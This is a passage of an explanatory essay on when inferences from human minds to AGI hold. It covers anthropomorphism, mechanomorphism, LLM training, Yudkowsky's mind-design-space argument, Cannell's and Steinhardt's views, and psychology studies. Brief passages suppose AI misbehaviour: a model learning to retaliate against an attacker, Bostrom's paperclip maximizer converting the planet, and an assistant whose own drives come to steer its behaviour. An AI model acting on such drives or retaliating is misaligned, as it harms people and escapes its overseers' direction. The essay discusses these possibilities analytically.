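# Reasoning from human intelligence to artificial general intelligence: how the inference works and where it fails

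## What the inference from people to machines is

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that can do a very wide range of intellectual tasks. Many definitions, though not all, use human ability as the threshold. Humans are the only general intelligence that anyone knows well, so people who predict what an AGI will be like tend to start from facts about humans, such as how fast children learn, how talents cluster in one person, how much better experts are than beginners, and where ambition and resentment come from. Human-based inference is the step from such a fact to the conclusion that an AI will have the same trait or limit.

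The inference from people to machines is sometimes sound. If no move prevents checkmate, a grandmaster loses and so does a chess program, and the cause is the same for both: the rules of chess. When the cause lies in human bodies or human history, a fact about people is much weaker evidence about machines.

### The plain form

In its simplest form, the inference is that people are generally intelligent and have trait T, so an AGI will have T too. This form is invalid, because the same reasoning would show that an AGI will have kidneys. The inference also needs a reason to think that T comes from general intelligence itself, or from something else that the machine shares with people. The causal check tests for such a reason by finding what produces T in people and then determining whether the same cause is present in the machine.

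Some arguments run the plain form backwards to claim that a system that learns slowly cannot be general. People pick up new skills from little experience, so an AGI would too, and a system that needs a great deal of data is therefore not an AGI. Joscha Bach of the California Institute for Machine Consciousness comes close to this view in an interview with Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*. Bach holds that a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet, and should need far less reading than a person does. Some of this may be a matter of definition. If "intelligence" means efficiency at acquiring skills, as the AI researcher François Chollet proposed in 2019, then a slow learner fails by definition and the claim involves no inference from people. If "general" means covering a wide range of tasks, the claim is empirical, and a system that got its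 breadth by reading nearly everything would refute it.

A second example is the prediction that an AI will mature as a child does. Children start out ignorant and impulsive, and with years and decent care most of them become sensible adults, so, the argument goes, an immature AI should become sensible too. Children mature because their brains develop on an inherited timetable and because they depend on other people for years. Someone who expects the same of a machine has to explain what in its training would have the same effect.

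The inference can also start from a human limit. One such argument is that recursive self-improvement (a process in which an AI improves AI systems, which then do more of the improving) must fizzle out, because no person has made themselves smarter without end and so no machine will. The human limit has at least two possible causes. People may fail because they cannot open their own brains and rewrite them, in which case the limit has little bearing on software. Or each improvement to a mind may be harder to find than the last, whoever is looking, in which case the limit has considerable bearing on software. We cannot determine which explanation is right just by observing that no person has done it.

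### The human yardstick in definitions of AGI

The habit of measuring machines against people is partly built into the term "artificial general intelligence". *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) traces the term to a 1997 paper by Mark Gubrud, who wanted a name for systems that match or beat the human brain in complexity and speed and can work almost anywhere a human intelligence would otherwise be needed. Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001 for a book that Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin published in 2007. That book describes AGI without comparing it to people, as a system with a reasonable degree of self-understanding and self-control that can solve varied problems, including ones it did not know about when it was created.

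Recent definitions mostly follow Gubrud's. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) requires AGI to match the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, divides these into ten domains taken from the theory behind human intelligence tests, and scores GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Burnell and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, also list ten faculties. They propose giving the same tasks to AI systems and a representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education, then reporting what share of the adults each system outperforms. They score what a system accomplishes, regardless of how. They also think that some parts of human cognition will probably turn out not to matter for machines, and that machines will probably have processes people lack.

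*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects more bluntly that human cognition is not general in any meaningful way, so a system that matched it would not be general either. This is a fair objection to the word "general" but a weaker one to the idea, because breadth comes in degrees and people have a lot of it. Goertzel's remark to Musser seems more accurate: "The human level is an arbitrary point." Musser separates breadth from skill, noting that a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate yet general. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argues in Musser's article that AGI came with language.

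Because AGI has so many definitions, people disagree about whether it already exists. Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig said in 2023 that it had arrived. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and Nvidia's chief executive Jensen Huang both said that AGI was here. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) notes that neither man named a definition or a test, and that no test is generally accepted.

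### Three habits that misjudge machines

*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) distinguishes two errors in judging an AI. One is missing real psychological organisation because it differs from the biological kind, and the other is inferring a human-like mind from fluent behaviour alone. The two errors don't come from separate bad habits, so a person can't simply correct overrating by thinking of AI as a machine, or underrating by thinking of it as a colleague.

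Anthropomorphism means assuming that a non-human thing has a human-like mind. It usually leads people to overrate the thing. Users of ELIZA, Joseph Weizenbaum's simple chatbot of the 1960s, credited it with understanding and empathy, and Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, argue that today's far more fluent systems strengthen this tendency. Experts anthropomorphize too. Ibrahim and Cheng (2025), in *Thinking beyond the anthropomorphic paradigm benefits LLM research*, examined hundreds of thousands of research articles and found that human-like terms for language models were common and spreading. But anthropomorphism can also lead people to underrate a machine. A chess player who suddenly lost all passion for the game would play badly. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue never had any passion, and anyone who pictured it as a grandmaster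 without passion would have wrongly expected it to play badly too.

That example comes from *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on If Anyone Builds It, the online supplement to a book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They use "mechanomorphism" to mean assuming that an AI must be rigid, literal and blind, like a stereotypical machine. (Freire and colleagues use the word to mean treating a non-machine as if it were a machine.) Garry Kasparov, then world chess champion, said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, because chess took intuition and imagination. In the first game of his 1996 match with Deep Blue, the program gave up a pawn for a kind of long-term advantage he thought no computer could see. Deep Blue had found this "intuitive" move by searching enormous numbers of positions. Kasparov lost that game, won the match, and lost the rematch a year later.

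The machine stereotype can also make people overestimate machines. Language models of 2024 counted unreliably unless they could run a program to do it or work through the steps in writing, but someone might trust them to count because machines are supposed to count without mistakes.

Anthropocentrism, the habit of judging all intelligence by human abilities, is harder to spot because it can look like rigour. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, describe two forms. One is to assume that whenever a machine fails a test, it lacks the ability being tested. In their best example, a team led by Yair Lakretz reported that people beat language models at matching verbs to distant subjects in deeply nested sentences. Andrew Lampinen then noticed that the people had received instructions, training and feedback, while the models had received only the task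 itself. When he added a few worked examples to the models' input, they did as well as the people or better, even on sentences more deeply nested than those the people had faced. The other form is to dismiss a success because the machine achieved it in a non-human way. Millière and Rathkopf reply that a machine with a general method of addition is competent at addition even if people don't add that way, whereas one that looks up sums in a giant memorised table is not.

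Anthropocentrism leads people to overrate machines when the human standard is an exam. A person who passes a hard professional exam can usually do much that the exam doesn't test, because those abilities tend to come together in people. A machine that passes may lack them, because mach ​ine ability is jagged, meaning that it is far above people's on some tasks and far below it on others that look similar.

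### How developers make and run a language model

Whether a human trait carries over to a machine depends on how the machine works. Most of the systems now in dispute are large language models. A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights in stages during training, and the weights store what the network learned.

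Pretraining comes first and is the largest stage. Developers gather an immense amount of text and cut it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network starts with random weights. For each position in the text it computes a probability for every token that might come next, and the training program compares this with the token that actually does. The penalty, or loss, at that position is

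loss = −log p(actual next token | tokens so far)

With natural logarithms, the loss is about 0.69 if the network gave the actual token a probability of one half, and about 4.6 if it gave it one in a hundred. The training program calculates which direction to change each weight to lower the loss, changes all the weights slightly in those directions, and repeats this across trillions of tokens. Rules of grammar and facts of geography end up in the weights, in some form, because they help with prediction, though nobody enters them by hand. This is why Agüera y Arcas regards next-word prediction as a special task that a system cannot get good at without learning a great deal about the world.

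A freshly pretrained model continues text, which is different from answering a question, so developers usually train it further on curated examples of good answers and then use reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task many times, a person or an automatic checker scores the attempts, and the training program adjusts the weights to make attempts like the high-scoring ones more probable. In mathematics and programming, a checker can often do the scoring alone by comparing the final answer with the correct one or running the code.

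Through such training, models like OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek's R1 learned to write out long intermediate reasoning before they answer. This helps because a network does only a limited amount of computation in the pass that produces each token. Millière and Rathkopf cite theoretical work showing that models of the standard design cannot solve many step-by-step problems in a single pass. Each intermediate token adds another pass, which can build on the earlier ones. A model that fails a problem when it must answer at once can therefore solve it when allowed to write out the steps.

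Developers normally fix a model's weights after training, so ordinary use doesn't change them, whereas a long conversation slightly changes a person's brain. *A Definition of AGI* singles out long-term memory storage as a critical weakness of the models of 2025. Developers can partly work around this by saving notes to a file and feeding them back in later, but the model then reads them much as it would read anyone else's notes.

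Without any change to its weights, a model can do in-context learning, which means using information in its current input. Lampinen's worked examples had their effect this way. The input can include instructions, documents, the conversation so far and the model's own earlier reasoning, and performance can depend heavily on whether it does. ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark that puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without telling it the goal. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on it with the organisers' standard setup and, according to the AGI Society, 99.9% with a setup that kept the model's reasoning available between requests.

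The weights are also a file, which a company can load onto thousands of machines so that identical copies serve different users at the same time. The copies diverge only because they receive different inputs and because each token is picked partly at random. If one copy works out something useful, the others don't have it until someone passes them the text or the developers train on it, which gives it to every copy of the new model at once. Clearing a copy's input returns it to its starting state. The forum post *Understanding differences between humans and intelligence-in-general to build safe AGI* begins its list of differences with copying and resetting, neither of which a human can do.

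### Where the warning came from

Doubts about using the human mind as the model for all minds are much older than language models. In 1984 the philosopher and computer scientist Aaron Sloman published "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds", which Ball (2022) quotes at length in *The Book of Minds*. Sloman rejected both a single border between things with and without minds and a smooth scale from less mind to more. He expected a space with many breaks in it, ranging from thermostats through bacteria and apes to machines of different kinds. Yampolskiy (2014), in *The Universe of Minds*, highlights two tasks that Sloman set, surveying what different minds can do and explaining those abilities by their underlying mechanisms. The second task resembles the causal check. Yampolskiy places all human minds in a small and very uniform part of mind design space, the set of all possible minds.

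Sloman told Ball that the field had largely ignored his thinking. Ball disagrees, and reports that several leading AI researchers credit the paper with a catalytic effect. Sloman's *An Alternative to Working on Machine Consciousness* describes his three decades of arguing that researchers should look beyond adult human minds to many other kinds of mind, natural and artificial.

*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001), published by the Singularity Institute, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares human and AI psychology at length. Yudkowsky called anthropomorphic thinking "the curse of futurists" and argued that it arises because people evolved instincts for predicting other minds when the only other intelligent minds around were human. As a result, people have no built-in warning about where those instincts stop working.

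Yudkowsky's main example is a punch in the nose. A person who is punched feels the adrenaline and makes a fist before thinking. The young AI he imagines registers an unexpected bad event and perhaps decides to stand somewhere else. When it understands people better, it works out that the punch was deliberate, and it can then try to block the fist, change the attacker's decision or remove the motive. Hitting back is not an obvious option, because harming the attacker does the AI no good in itself and helps only if attackers take the risk of retaliation into account. People skip this reasoning because evolution gave them the reflex to hit back, and a reflex that complicated does not appear in source code by accident.

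This is a careful causal check, but its conclusion depends on the AI starting nearly blank. Yudkowsky himself noted that a real AI would probably have read internet archives full of people punching back, and he conceded in a footnote that a fairly stupid AI might simply retrieve the response from human literature. Language models are much closer to the AI in the footnote than to the nearly blank one, because they are pretrained on that literature. A model that retaliated would not have the human reflex, but it could have learned to act as if it did.

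### What AI systems can do in late 2026

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic working with the company's model Claude, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, and two independent groups confirmed it the next day, according to Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026). Since September, AI had already helped solve hundreds of long-standing open problems in mathematics. Outside mathematics, OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scores 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of operating a computer, and ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 test, found that the model needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the test's levels. It is less clear how far such ability extends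 into ordinary life. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (2026) acknowledges that models that can solve the hardest problems in mathematics might still struggle to plan a wedding, and Goertzel, who uses Astra in his own work, told Musser that it only does faster what he could do himself.

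## How much one kind of mind can show about others

The best-known argument that we can learn very little about other kinds of minds from humans starts with population genetics. Yudkowsky (2006) drafted it for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, published in 2008.

### From genes to mind design space

Suppose a complicated piece of biological machinery needs ten parts, a different gene builds each part, and the machinery does nothing unless all ten are there. Suppose also that half the population carries each gene, independently of the other nine. The chance that a given person has the whole set is

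(1/2)^10 = 1/1,024

If a piece of mental machinery needed ten genes, each found in half the population, about one person in a thousand would have the working machinery, and nearly everyone else would carry a few useless parts. That person could not reliably pass it on, because a child gets a random half of each parent's genes and would usually miss some of the ten. Rarer genes make a full set even less likely. Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* gives an example in which six genes each occur in a tenth of the population, and only one person in a million has all six.

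Natural selection can't favour machinery that almost never works, so complex machinery has to evolve one gene at a time. In an example from *Evolutions Are Stupid (But Work Anyway)*, an earlier post by Yudkowsky, gene A is useful alone, but gene B gives its carriers a 5% advantage only if they also have A. While only 1% of the population has A, B's average advantage is 0.05%, so it barely spreads. Once A has spread to nearly everyone, B gives nearly its full 5% advantage and spreads too, and then a gene that depends on both can follow. By the time the machinery has dozens of parts, practically every member of the species has all of them. Robins, for example, all have wings, though their feathers vary in smoothness.

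Tooby and Cosmides, two founders of evolutionary psychology, gave the scholarly version of this in *On the Universality of Human Nature and the Uniqueness of the Individual* (1990). They tried to explain how there can be one human nature when every person is genetically unique. They concluded that genetic differences between people are mostly differences of degree in machinery that everyone has. They think many of these differences are side effects of a struggle with parasites, which favours people with unusual body chemistry.

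Yudkowsky then argues that artificial intelligences could differ from one another far more than people do. Joy, fear and anger appear in every known culture, along with the same facial expressions for them, as one would expect if everyone runs on the same machinery. On his map of mind design space, all humans fit in a tiny circle, all biological life fits in a slightly larger one, and the rest of the map contains all other possible minds. Two AI designs might have less in common with each other than a person has with a petunia, since the person and the petunia at least share some very old cell machinery. He concludes that the size of this space "outlaws anthropomorphism as legitimate reasoning". Elsewhere he calculates that a trillion bits can specify about two to the trillionth power different minds, so a claim about all of them has that many chances to be false.

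That last step doesn't follow, because a claim with a huge number of chances to be false can still be true if one cause makes it true every time. For example, all of those minds, however odd, lose at chess when they face a forced checkmate.

### Billions of people as one observation

A short calculation shows what the genetics does establish. Suppose someone wants to know whether intelligence requires some trait T. Before looking at any minds, they put the chance at 20%. If intelligence doesn't require T, they think a given kind of mind has a 50% chance of having it anyway. Then they look at people and find T. By Bayes' rule,

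P(required | people have T) = (0.2 × 1) / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 0.2 / 0.6 = 1/3

So the human case raises the probability that intelligence requires T from 20% to about 33%, but the odds are still two to one that it doesn't.

Seeing T in billions of people adds little to the evidence from one person. They all inherited the same machinery, so if one person has T, nearly everyone else will too, whether or not intelligence requires it. If a second person is 98% likely to share T even when intelligence doesn't require it, finding T in that person raises the probability that it does from 33.3% to 33.8%. If ten kinds of mind had arisen independently and all had T, the probability would be 99.6%. The octopus is perhaps the nearest thing to a second independent observation, because its last common ancestor with people was a simple animal that lived more than 500 million years ago, and its large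 brain evolved separately. Finding T in octopuses as well would raise the probability from one third to one half, at least for traits that an octopus's sort of intelligence could also require.

Readers of Yudkowsky's 2008 post *The Psychological Unity of Humankind* disputed its biology. One pointed out that gene B can spread while only 20% of the population has gene A. Selection for B is then a fifth as strong, which may be enough if B does no harm by itself. Some genes, including ones for disease resistance, help their carriers only while they are rare, so they neither spread to everyone nor disappear. Another reader suspected that human personality types persist in a similar way. Yudkowsky allows an exception for differences between the sexes, since neither sex can drive the other to extinction. Human minds may well vary more than "psychological unity" suggests. The calculation still holds,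 though, because it depends mostly on common ancestry. If two people have T because they inherited it from the same ancestors, the second person adds little evidence about what intelligence requires, even if other people lack T.

For other questions, people do count as many observations. Tooby and Cosmides mention that diet turns a female ant into a worker or a queen, but no diet will turn her into a dog. A biologist who studied a thousand ant colonies would learn a lot about what food does to ants and almost nothing about dogs. In the same way, comparing people with different schooling gives good evidence about what schooling does to a human brain.

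A single example can prove that something is possible. The human brain runs on about 20 watts and can learn languages and do physics, so no law of nature forbids a physical object from doing these things. Forecasts of AI based on the size of the brain start from this fact. But the human example doesn't show how easily intelligence arises, because any species able to ask would find that evolution had produced intelligence on its own planet, even if that happens on only one planet in a trillion.

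### What makes an analogy strong

In 1785 the philosopher Thomas Reid suggested that other planets might have inhabitants, because they resemble the Earth in many ways. They orbit the sun, get their light from it, and in some cases have moons. Most of these similarities have little to do with whether a planet can support life. Temperature and liquid water matter much more, and the Earth and Jupiter differ greatly in both.

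The philosopher of science Mary Hesse gave a good account of what goes wrong in such cases. She distinguished horizontal relations, the likenesses between two things, from vertical relations, which connect the features within each thing and are usually causal. A likeness supports the conclusion only if a vertical relation connects it to the trait being inferred. Paul Bartha later required that the person making the argument state how the known features and the trait are connected in the familiar case, and that no critical difference break that connection in the new one.

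A person who writes fluent Portuguese can nearly always understand it when someone speaks it, because people usually learn to listen long before they learn to write. A language model may write equally fluent Portuguese but have no way to take in sound. Its fluent writing isn't good evidence that it can understand speech, because it lacks the link between writing and listening that people have.

The numbers from the earlier example show how much this matters. Before looking at people, the chance that a machine has T was 20% plus half of the remaining 80%, or 60%. After looking at people, it is one third plus half of the remaining two thirds, or about 67%. Thus the human fact by itself moved the forecast by only seven points. Now suppose an investigation turns up what produces T in people. If the machine lacks that cause, so that the chance of its having an unrequired T drops from 50% to 5%,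 the forecast falls to 37%. If the machine has the cause and the chance rises to 95%, the forecast is 97%. (In practice the investigation would also change the one-third estimate that intelligence requires T, but the gap would remain large.)

This is the reason for the causal check, which has four steps:

1. State the human fact, including how good the evidence for it is.
2. Find what causes it in people, or list the candidates if there are several.
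3. Ask whether the machine has the same cause.
4. Look at what measurements of actual machines show.

If the answer at step three is no, the human fact is no longer evidence that the machine has the trait. The machine may still produce it in a different way, as Deep Blue did with its pawn sacrifice, which is why there is a fourth step.

In 2017 François Chollet argued against the idea that a machine could rapidly make itself far more intelligent. One of his reasons was that intelligence depends on a surrounding culture, since children who grow up in the wild do not develop human intelligence and can't acquire language later, though he noted that the evidence is scarce. *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2017) attributes this dependence to evolution. Children have always grown up among other people, so human brains could evolve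 to depend on company, and there was no selection for the ability to develop without it. Similarly, the visual part of the brain doesn't develop well without light in childhood, but if one child in ten had spent those years in total darkness throughout human evolution, the brain would very likely have evolved a way to manage without it. On this account the need for culture comes from human ancestry, which a machine doesn't share.

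MIRI uses the game of Go as its measure. Human masters learn from other players and a huge stock of recorded games, and the program AlphaGo also started from recorded games. Less than two years later, AlphaGo Zero started with no recorded games, played against itself for three days and became far better than any human.

This settles the matter for Go, but it is weaker evidence about intelligence in general, because Go has exact rules, a program can play itself millions of times, and the final board shows who won. MIRI anticipates this objection and asks why anyone should expect a sharp line between Go and the rest of thinking. There may be no sharp line, but the systems that later became broadly capable did so by pretraining on an enormous amount of human writing, which is a stored form of culture. So the fact about children probably has a second cause that machines do share, which is that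 a culture contains more than one learner can easily work out alone. MIRI was right about the cause it checked but seems to have missed this one.

### Possible minds and the minds engineers will build

To predict what an AI will be like, we need to know which part of mind design space its developers will reach. The size of the whole space doesn't help, because engineers don't pick minds at random. Similarly, nearly all possible strings of letters are gibberish, but we can safely bet that the next novel in the shops will contain sentences, because writers don't pick strings at random.

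In his reply to *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2012), a later version of the 2008 chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen agrees that engineering, like evolution, explores only a tiny fraction of possible designs. But he argues that both work by modifying what they already have. Engineers choose a platform, then adapt, test and refine it, so he thinks forecasters should study the platforms now in use. He expects an AI that reasons explicitly from the top down to fail differently from one whose abilities emerge from the bottom up, and an AI developed from self-driving cars to carry different risks from one developed from military robots.

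Engineers are freer than evolution, however. MIRI notes that evolution never gave an animal steel bones or wheels for limbs, because no series of small useful changes leads there. People can build skyscrapers and cars because a designer can change many parts at once and keep the result only if the whole thing works. The history of a technology therefore narrows the possibilities less than ancestry does in biology, though it still narrows them a great deal. Someone in late 2026 forecasting the AI of 2028 can start from large language models and the ways developers train them, and ignore most of Yudkowsky's map.

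A recent restatement of his argument relies less on the size of the space of possible minds. In *The space of minds* (2025), Andrej Karpathy also pictures a large space in which animals occupy a single point or a small cloud, but he emphasizes how animals got there. Evolution shaped them to survive in a dangerous physical world and to deal with rivals and allies, and it left them with fear, anger and a drive for status. AI developers optimize for other things. In an interview the month before, which the programmer Simon Willison excerpted on his blog, Karpathy said that AI starts from a different point because developers train it to imitate humans and the data they have put on the internet. This is a better argument than counting possible minds because it compares the processes that produce them. However, training AI to imitate people is also a reason to expect some human-like behaviour.

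The vast size of the space of possible minds is equally poor support for confident predictions that an AI will be unlike people. *If Anyone Builds It* predicts that a dangerous AI would be much more likely to be indifferent to humanity than to hate it. Yudkowsky and Soares base this prediction on the argument that training produces strange aims as a complex side effect, so the prediction is only as strong as that argument. The size of the space alone gives no basis for predicting indifference or anything else.

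### Cannell's objection

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and neuroscience, thinks the warning against anthropomorphism has done more harm than good in discussions of AGI. He argues that an AGI is by definition a system that thinks, and people are almost the only things that think, so if comparison with people is ever justified, it is justified for AGI. He adds that brains are efficient, so engineers looking for an efficient way to build intelligence will end up with something brain-like.

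He also appeals to the record of past predictions. By his account, people who expected AI to resemble humans predicted better than those who didn't. They predicted that networks inspired by the brain would succeed, that AGI would need a long education, and that it would have more human-like limitations than its designers might expect.

Yudkowsky's own chapter provides part of this record. Some early researchers had believed that layered artificial neural networks would become intelligent if trained by backpropagation, the standard method for working out how to adjust each weight. Yudkowsky compared their hopes to alchemy. Every leading language model now runs on descendants of those networks, so the people he criticised were right about the method. He objected that they had no good reason to expect success, which may have been true, but few readers would have finished the chapter expecting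 the method to work. The chapter also warns that researchers might accumulate working algorithms until they had an intelligent program without any deep understanding of how it worked, which describes much of what happened.

Cannell's other two successes are less clear. Today's models do need long training, but they train on far more text than a child hears or reads, and copies of a trained model need no training of their own. Some of the models' limitations are human-like, while others are bizarre. Image-recognition networks, for example, can mislabel a picture after changes too small for a person to notice. This looks like a deep difference from human vision, although in one set of experiments people did better than chance at classifying such altered images, even ones that looked like noise.

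The argument from a shared class faces Reid's problem with the planets. Grouping people and AGI as "things that think" supports inferences about traits that come from thinking, but not about traits that come from childhood, hormones or life in small groups. Cannell seems to accept this, since he sorts particular human traits by cause. He expects curiosity and a drive to gain influence over the world in any capable learner, because in his view no learner can cope with a complex environment without them. But he grants that a useful AI could do without the brain circuits for anger and mating. His remaining disagreement with his critics is mostly about how many human traits come from the general learning system and how many from special circuits, which is a question for neuroscience and for experiments on machines.

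His point about efficiency is more promising, because the need for efficiency could shape both brains and machines. How similar it makes them depends on which other constraints they share. Airliners and albatrosses both have long, thin wings because they are subject to the same physics of lift and drag, but only the albatross also has to fold its wings to sit on a nest.

### Forecasting from several anchors

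In 2022, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, proposed that forecasters use several "anchors", or classes of things that broadly resemble future AI, instead of looking for the single right comparison. He suggested they expect each anchor to mislead in a different way.

Current AI systems are the natural place to start because they exist and anyone can measure them. But Steinhardt expects larger systems to keep acquiring abilities that nobody designed and earlier trends did not reveal, and a forecaster who only extends existing trends will miss them.

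Human abilities give some guidance about what AI will be able to do. Steinhardt lists what people do well and current systems do badly, and expects sufficiently advanced systems to do those things too. He admits that this method doesn't predict when that will happen, and it also doesn't predict the order. In 2022 a forecaster could have listed both proving deep theorems and organising a wedding, but nothing about people would have suggested that AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis while its ability to organise a wedding was still in doubt.

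Steinhardt's third anchor is the thought experiment, especially the question of what a perfect optimizer would do. A famous example is Nick Bostrom's paperclip maximizer, an AI told to make paperclips that turns the whole planet into paperclip factories. Steinhardt values thought experiments because their conclusions can contradict what both present-day systems and intuitions about people suggest. He also thinks that people who rely on them tend to be too pessimistic, because they neglect facts about real neural networks, such as that training changes them smoothly and that researchers can inspect some of their inner workings. Early thought experiments imagined one AI far ahead of all other technology, whereas he expects many systems with a continuous range of abilities.

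One of his own thought experiments starts from in-context learning. At present, training mostly determines how a model behaves. But suppose an AI assistant runs for months and learns mainly from what it encounters. Its behaviour might then depend less on training and more on whatever drives it has, and the change could be sudden, because in-context learning is much faster than training. A forecaster would have reached this possibility less directly by studying current systems or people.

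Steinhardt and Cannell disagree about how much the human anchor should count. Cannell would give it most of the weight. Steinhardt replies that humans are a reference class with a single data point, while complex systems in general, such as economies and ecosystems, supply many more. He also suspects that people already build their intuitions about human behaviour into their idea of an intelligent agent, and so give the human case too much weight before they consciously use it. He proposes explicitly adding other anchors while still allowing discussion of humans.

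If he is right about those intuitions, the anchors are less independent than they look, and forecasters can't settle a conflict between them by counting how many support each answer. Take the question of whether future AI systems will learn lasting lessons from each day's work. Current systems suggest they won't, since their weights normally stay fixed in use, while the human example suggests they will. A perfect optimizer would also learn whatever helped it, but part of the appeal of that answer may come from imagining a very determined person. Forecasters can learn more from why people and current systems differ. People learn from experience because activity changes the connections in their brains, and they can't switch this off. Developers can change a model's weights whenever they like, but they mostly leave them alone after release because continual changes are expensive and hard to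 test. A forecast should therefore depend mainly on whether someone finds a cheap and reliable way to update a working model, and on how much customers would pay for it.

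## How people come to judge machines by themselves

Steinhardt suspected that intuitions about human behaviour shape people's idea of an intelligent agent before they consciously compare it with anyone. Psychologists have studied how people apply such intuitions to computers, pets and gods, and since 2023 several teams have measured what people expect of language models.

### Imagining oneself in another's place

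Most people guess how a friend will take bad news by imagining that they got the news themselves, noticing how they would feel, and adjusting for what they know about the friend. They are using their own brain as a model of the friend's, which works because the two brains are so alike. Yudkowsky and Soares argue on If Anyone Builds It that people have little choice, since nobody can predict another person by working through the firing of each neuron.

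Putting yourself in another mind's place gives wrong answers when that mind is different from yours, but the answers feel just as convincing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of pulp science-fiction magazines, whose covers showed bug-eyed alien monsters carrying off beautiful women but never men carrying off giant bugs. An insect-like creature from another planet would have no more reason to desire a woman than to desire a pine tree. Yudkowsky and Soares guess that the illustrators never worked out an evolutionary history that would explain such a desire. The illustrators put themselves in the alien's place, found the woman attractive, and drew an alien that did too.

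People can expect a machine to behave like a human without imagining themselves in its place, because they can also draw on what they have learned about humans in general. *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, a review of research on children and voice assistants, distinguishes this knowledge from what people know from being human themselves. For example, someone who has never had stage fright can still predict it in a nervous speaker.

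### When people see a mind in a thing

People don't treat every object this way. They may plead with a car that won't start but never think about the feelings of one that runs well. *On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) explains the variation with three factors.

One factor is how easily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit. Nicholas Epley says in Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* that giving an object eyes or a voice can be enough to make people think of it in human terms. A second factor is the desire to understand and control one's surroundings, which psychologists call effectance motivation. *Making Sense by Making Sentient* (Waytz, Morewedge and colleagues, 2010) reports five studies in which people anthropomorphized more when this desire was strengthened, for example by making a non-human agent seem less predictable. The last factor is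 the desire for company, so the theory predicts that lonely people will see more minds in things.

Freire and colleagues review a possible evolutionary reason for erring in this direction. Mistaking a windblown bush for a predator does little harm, but the opposite mistake can be fatal. People also need very few cues. In an experiment by Fritz Heider and Marianne Simmel, viewers who watched triangles and a circle move around a screen described a story of pursuit, fear and escape.

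A chatbot plausibly activates all three of Epley's factors because it talks, its answers are hard to predict, and it is available at any hour. Freire and colleagues suggest the term "linguistic pareidolia" for seeing a mind behind fluent text, as people see faces in clouds. They think that knowing the text comes from a computer may not prevent this. The three-factor theory predicts when people will attribute human traits to something, but not whether it has those traits.

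### Kasparov and Deep Blue

When Kasparov said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him, computers had already beaten two top grandmasters. His interviewer, Thierry Paunin, reminded him of this and asked whether a computer would ever be world champion. Kasparov called the idea ridiculous because, he said, a machine would always be a tool to help players work and prepare. He asked whether Paunin could imagine a machine writing a novel or poetry, or conducting the interview in Paunin's place.

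On 10 February 1996, in the first game of Kasparov's match with Deep Blue, the computer pushed a pawn to a square where he could easily capture it. He later called this "a wonderful and extremely human move". The move broke up his pawns and opened the board, and he thought he might have played it himself in the computer's position. He saw no forced way for the computer to win the pawn back, but he sensed that it probably could. He hadn't thought a computer capable of such a move, and he wrote that he could smell a new kind of intelligence across the table.

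After losing that game, Kasparov avoided giving the computer any concrete goal to calculate towards. When it could find no material to win and no king to attack, it played without a plan. He won the match by three games to one and concluded that he had seen signs of intelligence, but "a weird kind, an inefficient, inflexible kind". He thought this left him a few more years on top, but he lost the rematch in 1997.

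Yudkowsky and Soares regard expecting a machine to play chess mechanically as the same mistake as anthropomorphism with an extra step, though it looks like the opposite. On their account, Kasparov started with a human player and subtracted the parts that seemed least mechanical, such as intuition and imagination, which left a player that made the "logical" moves and missed the "creative" ones. But those words describe how a human finds a move or feels about it. Deep Blue searched for winning moves, and most of the moves that humans call inspired are winning moves. Yudkowsky and Soares compare Kasparov's expectation to thinking that a robotic arm will fail because it has no blood in it. Anthropomorphism and mechanomorphism both assume that only the human way works, so the first concludes that a working mind must be human-like, and the second that a mind that isn't human-like can't work.

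They admit that they are guessing at Kasparov's thoughts, and part of his mistake has a simpler explanation. His tactics worked in 1996, so he had correctly identified a weakness in the machine. He may just have assumed, without picturing a human with parts missing, that a weakness of the programs he knew would last. The theory fits the pawn sacrifice better. Kasparov would have found that move by instinct, and he seems to have inferred that a player without instinct couldn't find it.

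Kasparov was right that something like intuition helps. Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs today, uses a neural network to estimate how good a position is and also searches ahead, and it plays worse without either part. But he was wrong to think that search alone could never produce the moves he associated with intuition.

### Do people use themselves as the model?

*Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) tested how much people rely on their own abilities when they judge an AI. In January 2023, 203 online workers in the United States each answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set they estimated their own score and that of a partner, which was either another person or an "AI system". The researchers chose language models, variants of UnifiedQA and Zero-shot-CoT, that were about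 as accurate on each topic as the human partners. Differences between the estimates for human and AI partners therefore came mainly from what people believed about AI.

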